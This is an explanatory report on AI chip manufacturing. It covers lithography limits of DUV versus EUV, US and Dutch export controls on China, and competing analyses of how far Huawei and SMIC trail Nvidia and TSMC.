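# Advanced chip manufacturing and AI: dependence on leading foundries, and how far older lithography can go

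## How a chip is printed, and who may buy the machines

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors and the wiring that connects them. Transistors are the electronic switches that do the chip's arithmetic. Chipmakers form these circuits by lithography, a kind of printing with light, and how finely they can print largely determines how many transistors fit on a chip. The chips that train and run the most capable AI systems need some of the finest printing in the industry. Very few factories can do it, and most of the output comes from one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

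The newest lithography machines print with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is still their only manufacturer, according to Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, and export restrictions keep the machines out of China. Chinese chipmakers, above all Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), use older machines that print with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. They have made denser chips with these machines than many people expected, but at higher cost and with more faulty chips. Analysts disagree about how much the reliance on DUV limits Chinese AI, and much of the disagreement is about what light can print and which machines a Chinese factory can buy.

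### From wafer to die

Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how the factory processes it. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer, then another coats the film with photoresist, which reacts to light. In the lithography machine, light carries the pattern of a reticle, a plate holding the blueprint for one layer, through optics that shrink the image and focus it on the resist. With the most common type of resist, the areas that the light strikes become soluble. Developing washes them away, leaving open channels, and gases or chemical baths then etch the pattern into the material below. At some stages the factory also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which forms the transistors. It then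 strips the remaining resist and starts again with the next film.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and can take four months to go from design to mass production. Each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), an accuracy engineers call "overlay". Chipmakers with EUV machines use them for the layers with the smallest features and print the others with DUV. A factory without EUV can therefore still print most of a leading chip's layers with DUV, but has difficulty with the few that matter most for density.

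When the last layer is finished, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, each a piece of silicon with a complete circuit on it. A wafer may hold thousands of small dies or a few dozen large ones. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell.

Intel and Samsung are among the few companies that both design and manufacture chips. Nvidia and AMD are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay other companies to make them. Companies that manufacture other people's designs are called foundries. TSMC is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the most advanced in China. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and relies on foundries to make them. Its Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. A factory's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

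A foundry offers its customers a choice of processes, also called nodes. A process is a complete recipe for making chips, with a name such as "7 nm" or "N3". These names are a poor guide to size. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* calls the nanometre names fanciful. For example, ASML's specifications give a resolution of 13 nm for a machine it sells for making "3 nm" chips.

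Two other measures, pitch and transistor density, are more useful. Pitch is the combined width of one line and one gap in a repeating pattern. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of area, in millions per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts TSMC's N3P process at about 224 MTr/mm² and N+3, SMIC's densest process in mass production, at 113. Densities are comparable only when they are counted by the same method, because memory cells pack far more tightly than general logic and the result depends on the mix.

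### How fine a line light can draw

One formula governs the smallest pattern that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the pitch, which equals the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect, as ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* explains. The coefficient k1 covers everything else engineers can adjust. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* mentions the angle at which light hits the reticle, the shape of the beam, and deliberate distortions of the blueprint that cancel errors in the image. A manufacturer can therefore print finer lines by shortening the wavelength, increasing the numerical aperture or lowering k1.

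The aperture equals the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer times the sine of the widest angle at which light arrives. A sine never exceeds 1, so in air the aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion lithography raises this limit by filling the gap with purified water. Mack (2004), in *Summer04 ask the expert*, gave water's index at this wavelength as about 1.45 and expected a practical maximum aperture of 1.3 to 1.35. The immersion machine in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* has an aperture of 1.35, the top of that range.

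Diffraction sets the lower limit on k1. A reticle with evenly spaced lines splits the light into beams, called orders, and the finer the pitch, the wider the angle between them. At least two orders must pass through the lens, because lines form only where orders interfere, and a single order lights the wafer evenly. Neighbouring orders are 1/pitch apart in spatial frequency, and the lens accepts frequencies up to aperture/wavelength on either side of its centre.

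*Depth of Focus*, from a guide to optical lithography, works out the simplest case, in which the light falls straight onto the reticle. The undiffracted beam passes through the middle of the lens and the two first orders land on either side of it. At the finest printable pitch these two beams just catch the edge, which means that

1/pitch = aperture/wavelength

The half-pitch is then 0.5 × wavelength/aperture, and k1 is 0.5.

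Tilting the light improves on this. The undiffracted beam can enter at one edge of the lens while a first-order beam enters at the opposite edge, so the two beams are separated by the full width of the lens and

1/pitch = 2 × aperture/wavelength

The half-pitch falls to 0.25 × wavelength/aperture. *Super-resolution Imaging by Evanescent Wave Coupling to Surface States on Effective Gain Media* (Mehrotra, 2012) describes the same arrangement, two plane waves from opposite ends of the aperture, as one way to reach the lowest possible k1. At any finer pitch, the second beam misses the lens, so the wafer receives uniform light, and a better resist cannot recover lines that are absent from the image.

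Real machines cannot quite reach a k1 of 0.25. The best light source is a dipole, two small spots at opposite edges of the lens. Because the spots must have some width, Mack put the practical limit at about 0.28. A dipole also prints lines in only one direction. With 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, the formula gives a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm, which is a pitch of 80 nm. ASML's own ratings for the NXT:2050i are close to this: 40 nm with a four-spot source and 38 nm with a dipole, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27. Even at the theoretical minimum of 0.25, the pitch would be about 71 nm.

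EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists standard machines with a numerical aperture of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nm, and a newer "High NA" series with a numerical aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nm. The k1 values for EUV below follow from these figures.

| | Immersion DUV | EUV | High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm | 13.5 nm |
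| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| k1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Half-pitch | 40 nm | 13 nm | 8 nm |
| Pitch | 80 nm | 26 nm | 16 nm |

The wavelength of EUV is 14 times shorter than that of DUV, but its lines are only about three times finer, mostly because its aperture is a quarter as large. EUV machines focus with mirrors and can't use water to increase the aperture. ASML describes 13 nm as unreachable with DUV, which is true of a single exposure. A chipmaker can go below the 80 nm pitch by multi-patterning, which builds one fine pattern through several exposures or several rounds of coating and etching. SMIC has relied on this technique for everything it has achieved beyond the limit of its machines.

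### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single die or the finished device that goes into a server. An AI chip in the second sense contains several dies of different kinds, from different suppliers.

The logic dies do the computing. Their size is limited because a lithography machine exposes a wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle ASML's machines can expose is 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 mm², according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. The immersion DUV machines have the same limit. Leading AI dies come close to it, and a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 82 dies of that size, fewer in practice because rectangular dies don't fit neatly along its round edge. Designers who want more silicon have to put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two dies of nearly the maximum size. Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, also has two, but they are only about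 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² in the earlier Ascend 910C. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because smaller dies gave a better yield on SMIC's process.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside the logic dies. It is needed because arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives late. Fast memory matters most when a language model writes its answer, since the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory repeatedly. Reading the user's prompt involves more calculation for each byte moved, so slower memory causes less delay.

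Thousands of fine wires, too densely packed for an ordinary circuit board, connect the memory to the logic. They run through an interposer, which sits beneath all the dies and is usually a thin piece of silicon with copper wiring and no transistors. The industry calls this kind of assembly advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. In Blackwell, the package holds the two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. A shortage of logic wafers, memory stacks or packaging capacity therefore holds up the finished AI chip.

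The usual unit for comparing different companies' chip output is the H100-equivalent, the rated computing throughput of a single Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. To count a company's production, Epoch AI divides each chip's rated processing power by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips made. By this measure, an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100.

H100-equivalents are based on chip specifications and ignore memory, networking and software. Nvidia's B300 has a peak of 13.5 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) in a low-precision number format, almost 7 times the Ascend 950's 2. But its memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes a second, against 4 for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend with the faster memory, so its advantage is only twofold on work that depends on memory. Software favors Nvidia, whose tools are far more mature, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's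 chips to deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalent rating suggests. Correcting for these factors could erase a twofold difference in H100-equivalents, but a twentyfold difference is too large to overturn.

### Who lost access to what

The restrictions began in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security named Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Anyone sending them goods or technology covered by American export rules now needed a licence, and the Bureau would review applications with a presumption of denial.

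HiSilicon could still design chips with American software and have foreign foundries make them on American equipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce closed this gap in May 2020 with the rule described in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. It extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with certain American equipment, if the factory knew they were going to Huawei. Foundries had 120 days to deliver what they had already started. Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020) reported that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May. TSMC planned no shipments to Huawei after 14 September. Huawei recovered through SMIC, which in 2023 made the Kirin 9000S phone processor for it on N+2, the foundry's second-generation process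 in the 7 nm class.

China lost access to EUV machines when an export licence lapsed. The machines fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. China is not a member, so ASML needs the Dutch government's permission for each sale there. *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020) reported that a licence for a Chinese customer, widely believed to be SMIC, had expired in June 2019 and that ASML was still waiting for a new one the following January. Because most of the machine's parts come from Europe, the US government could not block the sale directly, and it appears to have pressed the Dutch government instead. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) dates the restriction on EUV sales to 2019.

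In October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from a single company to all of China. The rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) restrict China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips. According to DIGITIMES, they took effect in three stages: the controls on manufacturing items on 7 October, limits on Americans' support for certain Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and the controls on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

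The Netherlands then restricted the more advanced immersion DUV machines too. ASML has needed a licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion models since September 2023, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement*. The government officially decides case by case, but ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in January 2024 that he expected no licences to export these models to China, and that a handful of Chinese factories would not get the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i either, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). The Dutch government took over licensing of those two older models from the United States in September 2024, as ASML (2024) announced.

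The older and newer immersion machines use the same 193 nm light, so withholding the newer ones has little effect on the resolution of a single exposure. A Chinese factory mainly loses alignment accuracy. heise online gives an overlay (alignment error) of 1.6 nm for a model that ASML may still sell to China and less than 1 nm for its latest. The difference matters most in multi-patterning, where the patterns from successive exposures must interleave precisely.

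The last restriction in the table is on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States added to its export controls in December 2024. By then, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI's count.

| Date | Who lost access | To what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates | Goods and technology under US export rules, except by licence | Bureau of Industry and Security |
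| June 2019 | Chinese chipmakers | EUV machines, after a Dutch licence expired | *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension*; ASML |
| 15 May 2020 | Huawei and HiSilicon | TSMC and other foundries that use US equipment, except by licence | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| 7 to 21 October 2022 | Chinese chip buyers and factories | Certain high-end chips, and equipment and American help for making them | Bureau of Industry and Security; DIGITIMES |
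| 1 September 2023 | Chinese chipmakers | NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV machines, except by Dutch licence | ASML |
| 6 September 2024 (announced) | Chinese chipmakers | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines, with Dutch licences replacing US ones | ASML |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI chip makers | Foreign HBM | Epoch AI |

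## Three views of how much the manufacturing limit matters

Everyone in this debate accepts that Chinese chipmakers lack the newest lithography machines and that Nvidia's chips are better than Huawei's, but they disagree about the consequences. One group of analysts expects China to stay far behind in AI computing until at least 2030, because its chips are weaker and fewer and Nvidia keeps improving (the widening-gap view). Huawei's executives and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the limit raises China's costs without stopping its progress, since better design, stacked dies and large clusters can provide much of the improvement that used to come from smaller transistors (the workaround view). A third argument is that shortages of memory and packaging limit production before lithography does (the memory-first view).

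### The widening gap

A company's output of AI computing is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each, so a company that trails on both is much further behind in total than on either one. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the rated computing power, for roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total. Export controls reduce both numbers. Restrictions on lithography machines and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can produce, and the lack of EUV keeps the transistors on those chips less dense.

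Nvidia can also use every workaround available to Huawei. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to perform four times as well as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the 970's process to be only about 20% denser, so most of the gain would have to come from putting more silicon in each package. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages and using denser silicon in them.

These advantages multiply. Nvidia plans to ship its Feynman generation in 2028, on a TSMC process about twice as dense as SMIC's best at that time. Feynman will reportedly also stack two layers of logic, which would bring its lead in transistors per unit of area to nearly fourfold. Huawei does not plan to stack logic in an Ascend chip until 2030.

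The gap therefore grows even if Huawei meets its targets. Epoch AI expects a single Nvidia chip to have about 17.5 times the performance of a Huawei chip on paper in 2027. The Ascend 970 would be Huawei's first chip to come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200 arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

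Chris McGuire had reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He calculated from Nvidia's and Huawei's roadmaps that the gap between their best chips would grow from fivefold to seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. The computing needed to train a leading model has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, so China's shortage could worsen even as its factories expand.

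McGuire also sees a warning in Huawei's plans, which give the Ascend 950 lower processing performance than the older 910C. This may be because TSMC had illicitly made most of the earlier dies and SMIC was struggling to replace them with equally powerful ones.

McGuire thinks the gap matters so much because computing power is the one part of AI in which the United States has a clear lead. China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. On this reasoning, Huawei's difficulties are evidence that the controls work, and selling China better American chips would give away that lead.

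In an April 2026 interview with Huang, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describing himself as a devil's advocate, argued that a temporary lead could be valuable even if China eventually caught up. Anthropic had recently held back its Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and was giving American companies time to repair them. Patel argued that the country with more computing power reaches such models first and can use its lead to prepare. He said it can also run more copies, which matters because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

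Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Huawei will catch up before 2030, but does not rule out an eventual recovery. Chinese AI companies that are short of Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to make Ascend chips work well. In doing so, they find faults that Huawei can fix, and better software would attract more users, who would find more faults. Stacked logic might also bring gains after 2030.

### Workarounds at a higher price

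He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, has made the most developed argument that China can progress without the newest machines. In a Reuters profile, Pan and Baptista describe her as a symbol of China's determination to survive American sanctions. She presented the argument in a conference address in Shanghai on 25 May 2026 and in a paper published the same day, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026).

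She starts from the paper's argument that the gains from shrinking transistors have flattened beyond the 7 nm class. Designing a chip for a 2 nm process costs more than a billion dollars, and the cost per transistor has stopped falling and is now rising at the leading edge. Huawei faced this problem early because of the export controls. "Geometric scaling plateaued for us six years ago," she said in the address, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026).

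The next step is a claim about why shrinking ever helped. Smaller transistors switched faster, signals had less distance to travel, and data crossed fewer boundaries between components. In each case the user gained time. Huawei therefore proposes to measure progress by delay, written τ (tau), instead of by size. The paper treats the delay of a whole system as a function of the delays at four levels:

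τ = f(τ transistor, τ circuit, τ chip, τ system)

Engineers can reduce any of them by using less resistive wiring in a circuit, bringing memory closer to the processor, or simplifying the network between chips. Shrinking the transistor becomes one method among many, and a factory without EUV can still use the others. He Tingbo reports that Huawei's experience suggests an improvement of about 1.3 times a year for phones and up to 10 times a year for AI workloads, where engineers can speed up something in every layer of a large system.

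Huawei's main substitute for a denser process is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two bonded layers of transistors. Huawei reports that this raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by more than half without a new process. Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts the current gap between TSMC and the Huawei-SMIC partnership at about five years. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips in 2028, so meeting Huawei's target would narrow the gap to three years.

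For AI, the argument is about the network rather than the chip. According to Huawei, moving data accounts for more than 80% of the energy that a large AI cluster uses, and storing it accounts for more than 70% of the system's cost. If so, faster connections could be worth at least as much as faster arithmetic, and Huawei has been building networks for decades. The paper concludes that "competitive performance no longer requires perpetual residence on the leading edge of lithography". In Shanghai she called the solution "feasible and affordable", Jacobs reported in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines*.

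She also lists unsolved problems. Design software can't yet treat several stacked dies as one circuit, and differences between bonded wafers may disrupt the chip's timing. Energy use is also a problem, because a system that runs ten times faster on ten times the power satisfies the theory but could still need more electricity than the grid can supply.

Huang thinks China can use electricity to make up for weaker chips. AI work divides easily among many processors, he told Patel, so a country with plenty of power can "gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". In his view, efficiency is vital in the United States, where electricity is scarce, but matters less in a country with empty data centers that already have power. He compared 7 nm chips to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and said that developers had trained most of the models then in use on Hopper. He also said that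 better algorithms can bring a tenfold gain while hardware improves by about 25% a year, and that China has half of the world's AI researchers.

Other Huawei executives had made similar arguments before the address. Founder Ren Zhengfei told state media in June 2025 that Chinese chips were one generation behind Nvidia's but that Huawei was finding ways to improve their performance, according to Fortune (2025). Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports two speeches from that August. Board member Tao Jingwen said that China should be able to largely overcome the American limits on its computing power. Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, described the strategy as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power.

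Both companies have a commercial interest in this view. Huawei sells the workarounds, and Huang has estimated that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion a year if Nvidia could compete there.

### Whether restrictions speed up self-sufficiency

Huang goes further and says that the controls have strengthened the industry they were supposed to hold back. "The export control was a failure," he said in Taiwan in May 2025, as Axios (2025) reported. He argues that Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's best chips settle for the "second best" option, as quoted by DW, and that many turn to Huawei. Chinese chipmakers gain a protected market, and the controls also gave them "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). Developers then adapt their models to Chinese hardware,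 and Huang expects many of them to stay with it because switching computing platforms takes a lot of time and work.

According to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, the company's share of China's AI chip market fell from almost 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50% in May 2025. A year later he said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies* reports that he said the US restrictions had created opportunities for Chinese start-ups.

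Market share is weak evidence for the claim, though. Nvidia's share would fall once it could not sell its best products, whether or not Chinese chips were improving faster. Beijing's ambitions are also older than the controls. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an article for Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) note that the government's 2017 AI plan had already named hardware as a weakness, and heavy investment followed. Patel argued that continued sales of Nvidia chips might not have delayed Huawei much, because Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years and Chinese companies built successful rivals anyway.

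Huawei's change of suppliers is better evidence. Before the restrictions, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and the only customer for its first EUV process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). With that access, Huawei had little reason to depend on SMIC. After it was cut off from TSMC and Western design software, it moved its phone chips to SMIC and worked with SMIC and Chinese universities on their own design tools. SMIC is now licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. Controls aimed at SMIC alone become less effective as that knowledge spreads.

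Huang could be right about the effect of the controls and McGuire about the gap, because a country can make all its own AI chips and still have far fewer and weaker ones than its rival.

SemiAnalysis takes a position between the two. It says export controls "changed China's optimization problem rather than ending it". SMIC has matched the logic density of an older TSMC process, but with a more complicated method, and each further step will cost more. Ahmad and Wagner say China is not closing the gap with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. But they argue that Chinese chips could still matter strategically if they become good enough for phones, networks, security-sensitive work and inference (running models that have already been trained).

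### Memory first

Epoch AI argues that HBM is what limits Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million logic dies in 2025, but only enough HBM to complete 200,000 to 300,000 chips. When HBM is the limit, a better logic process does little to raise chip output, because the extra dies have no memory to go with them.

The shortage extends beyond China. Nvidia has the world's largest supply of HBM, but Epoch AI reports that the company is reducing the memory planned for its next flagship because of high prices and limited supply. Packaging can also delay production. Each die or memory stack added to a package increases the chance that something fails and the amount of good silicon lost if it does. Huawei faces this risk because most of its planned gains through 2028 depend on larger packages.

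He Tingbo also expects memory and packaging to become more important, but her conclusion is more hopeful. She argues in her paper that AI is forcing logic and memory back together after decades as separate industries, and that influence over chip production is moving to the companies that make memory and packages. This suits Huawei's argument because China has large packaging firms and can still buy many of the machines for bonding dies together.

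Lithography may still be part of the memory problem. Patel told Huang that the most advanced HBM requires EUV machines. Huang rejected this and said that China has plenty of HBM2, an older type, and could join more chips together to make up for HBM2's lower speed. If Patel is right, the restriction on EUV machines limits both the processor and its memory.

The memory-first view also weakens over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times to 9 times, so the weakness of Huawei's chips becomes a larger part of the problem. Huawei could stretch scarce memory by pairing it with more logic, but that would require more wafers from SMIC and might only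 replace the memory shortage with a wafer shortage.

### Where the views part

Many of these authors hold parts of more than one view. Epoch AI makes the fullest case both for the widening gap and for memory as the first constraint. Blablová and Rahman agree with the workaround view that Chinese developers can train leading models on weaker chips, but they think the cost puts those developers at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Huang says that China has enough computing power and also that the United States has 100 times more than anywhere else.

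The sides disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Epoch AI and McGuire measure Huawei against Nvidia, while He Tingbo mostly measures Huawei's new chips against its old ones. Huang compares China's computing power with what a particular task requires, so in his view China needs only enough chips for that task. When Patel raised the danger of a Chinese model like Mythos, Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing, which China already had in abundance. Patel answered that no set amount is enough, because any additional computing power allows a better model or more copies of it. If Patel is right, a twenty-fivefold gap remains a serious handicap even after China has enough chips to train a leading model.

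The table lists each view's predictions on seven more specific questions. Few of the authors address all seven, so some entries are inferred from their premises rather than taken from forecasts they stated.

| Question | Widening-gap view | Workaround view | Memory-first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a newer process give an AI chip? | About twice the density, which multiplies every other improvement | Smaller gains than in the past, at a rising price | Better chips, but few extra ones while memory is short |
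| How far can older lithography shrink circuits? | To about the 5 nm class by 2030 | Far enough to provide layers for stacking | Far enough that memory runs short first |
| What does the older method cost? | Enough to limit both the number and the quality of chips | More per chip, but an affordable amount | Less than the memory shortage costs in unfinished chips |
| What limits the number of chips? | Memory now, with SMIC's capacity and yield also holding output down | No lasting limit, since China has plenty of logic and older HBM | HBM, until Chinese production grows around 2028 |
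| Can stacking replace a denser process? | Only in part, and Nvidia will stack denser dies sooner | Yes, with density equal to a 1.4 nm process by 2031 | It helps most where it brings memory closer to logic |
| Can clusters of weaker chips train and run leading models? | Yes, but China can build too few of them to compete | Yes, with abundant electricity and fast networks | Yes, as far as the supply of memory allows |
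| What could lift the limit? | Chinese EUV machines, probably after 2030, or looser export rules | Chinese industry itself, spurred on by the restrictions | More Chinese HBM, or renewed access to foreign supplies |

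## What the newest processes give an AI chip, and why TSMC makes most of them

A denser process lets a designer fit more arithmetic units on a die and use less energy for each calculation. AI chips benefit from both because they mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers, and thousands of identical units can share that work. Doubling the number of units can nearly double the output, as long as the memory delivers data fast enough and the chip stays cool.

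Heat is often the harder limit. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges the wires and transistors connected to it. The energy this takes depends on their capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage) and on the square of the voltage:

energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage²

Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, and better transistors also work at a lower voltage. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves 19% of the energy. Without such savings, a die of the same size with twice as many transistors would draw about twice the power, and its designer would have to slow it down to stop it overheating.

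TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in late 2025. It is the company's first process to replace "fin" transistors with nanosheets, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). In a fin transistor, the gate (the electrode that turns the current on and off) covers three sides of a thin ridge of silicon. In a nanosheet transistor, it surrounds the silicon completely. This gives the gate tighter control, so less current leaks when the transistor is off and the chip can run at a lower voltage.

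Moving to the next process now brings fairly modest gains. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei compared N2 with A14, which is due in volume production in 2028. A14 will use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, or run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, and fit close to 20% more transistors in the same area. A designer who filled all the extra room with arithmetic units would get about 20% more work from a die of the same size, for 10 to 16% less power. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop such a process, build the factories and reach high volume.

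Nvidia's own improvements are much larger than that. According to Epoch AI, the company says its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Rubin moves to a denser process, from TSMC's 4NP to N3P, but a 25 to 30% cut in power allows only 1.3 to 1.4 times as many calculations for the same energy. If the move to N3P brings a similar cut, most of Rubin's gain comes from other changes, such as chip design and faster memory.

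### Where the B300's lead comes from

Nvidia's B300 is rated 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Part of the difference comes from the amount of silicon. The B300's two logic dies cover about 1,700 mm², 2.1 times the Ascend's two, which cover about 800 mm².

Density is harder to estimate. SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, while TSMC makes the B300 on 4NP, for which Epoch AI gives no density. 4NP's density should fall between N+3's 113 MTr/mm² and N3P's 224 MTr/mm², since 4NP is at least as advanced as N+3 and a generation older than N3P. Density therefore contributes a factor of between 1 and 2.

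The remaining 1.6 to 3.2 has to come from everything else, including the design of the arithmetic units, the clock speed, the power each chip can draw, and how well data moves inside it.

| | B300 | Ascend 950 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of logic dies | about 1,700 mm² | about 800 mm² | 2.1 |
| Transistor density (MTr/mm²) | between 113 and 224 | 113 | 1 to 2 |
| Design, clock speed, power and other factors | | | 1.6 to 3.2 |
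| Peak FP4 performance (petaflops) | 13.5 | 2 | 6.75 |

Nvidia's older H100 has a single logic die with roughly the same area as the Ascend's two combined. It is still about twice as fast, delivering 2 petaflops in the eight-bit FP8 format compared with the Ascend's 1.

Nvidia has also made large gains without a new process. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes both the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, on closely related processes called 4N and 4NP. Yet the B300's peak speed in FP4 is 6.8 times the H100's in FP8, a gain as large as Nvidia's whole lead over the Ascend 950. Joining two large dies in one package accounts for a factor of 2. Halving the length of each number, from eight bits to four, typically doubles the speed again, although a four-bit number can take only 16 values and is too coarse for some calculations. The remaining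 factor of about 1.7 comes from better design, more power and small refinements to the process.

This supports the workaround view up to a point. But Huawei's Ascend 950 has already taken both steps, using two dies and FP4, and is still far behind. The most obvious step left is to make the dies bigger, which depends on the factory. If Huawei kept the dies small to get a better yield from SMIC, as Epoch AI thinks, then the manufacturing limit also caused the difference in area and explains a factor of between 2.1 and 4.2.

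The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, the Ascend version with faster memory, though Huawei has published no price. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much FP4 performance per dollar, and the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

### How TSMC came to make nearly all of them

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip production. TrendForce put its share of all foundry work, including older and simpler chips, at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung in second place, according to 世界新聞網's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工*. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong said of TSMC, "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories."

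ASML also sells EUV machines to Samsung and Intel, so better machines don't explain why TSMC makes most AI chips. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt the newest High-NA machines until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. In *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October call with investors, 张 (2026) reports that Wei said adopting them later than competitors was not a disadvantage.

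Experience matters more, because a new process starts out with many faults, and engineers trace them by studying the wafers that come off the line. A factory with more orders processes more wafers and finds the causes sooner. Even TSMC had yield problems with N3B, the first version of its 3 nm process, and N3B cost too much for the density it offered, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Many more customers adopted its successor, N3E, which has slightly larger dimensions and needs far fewer EUV layers.

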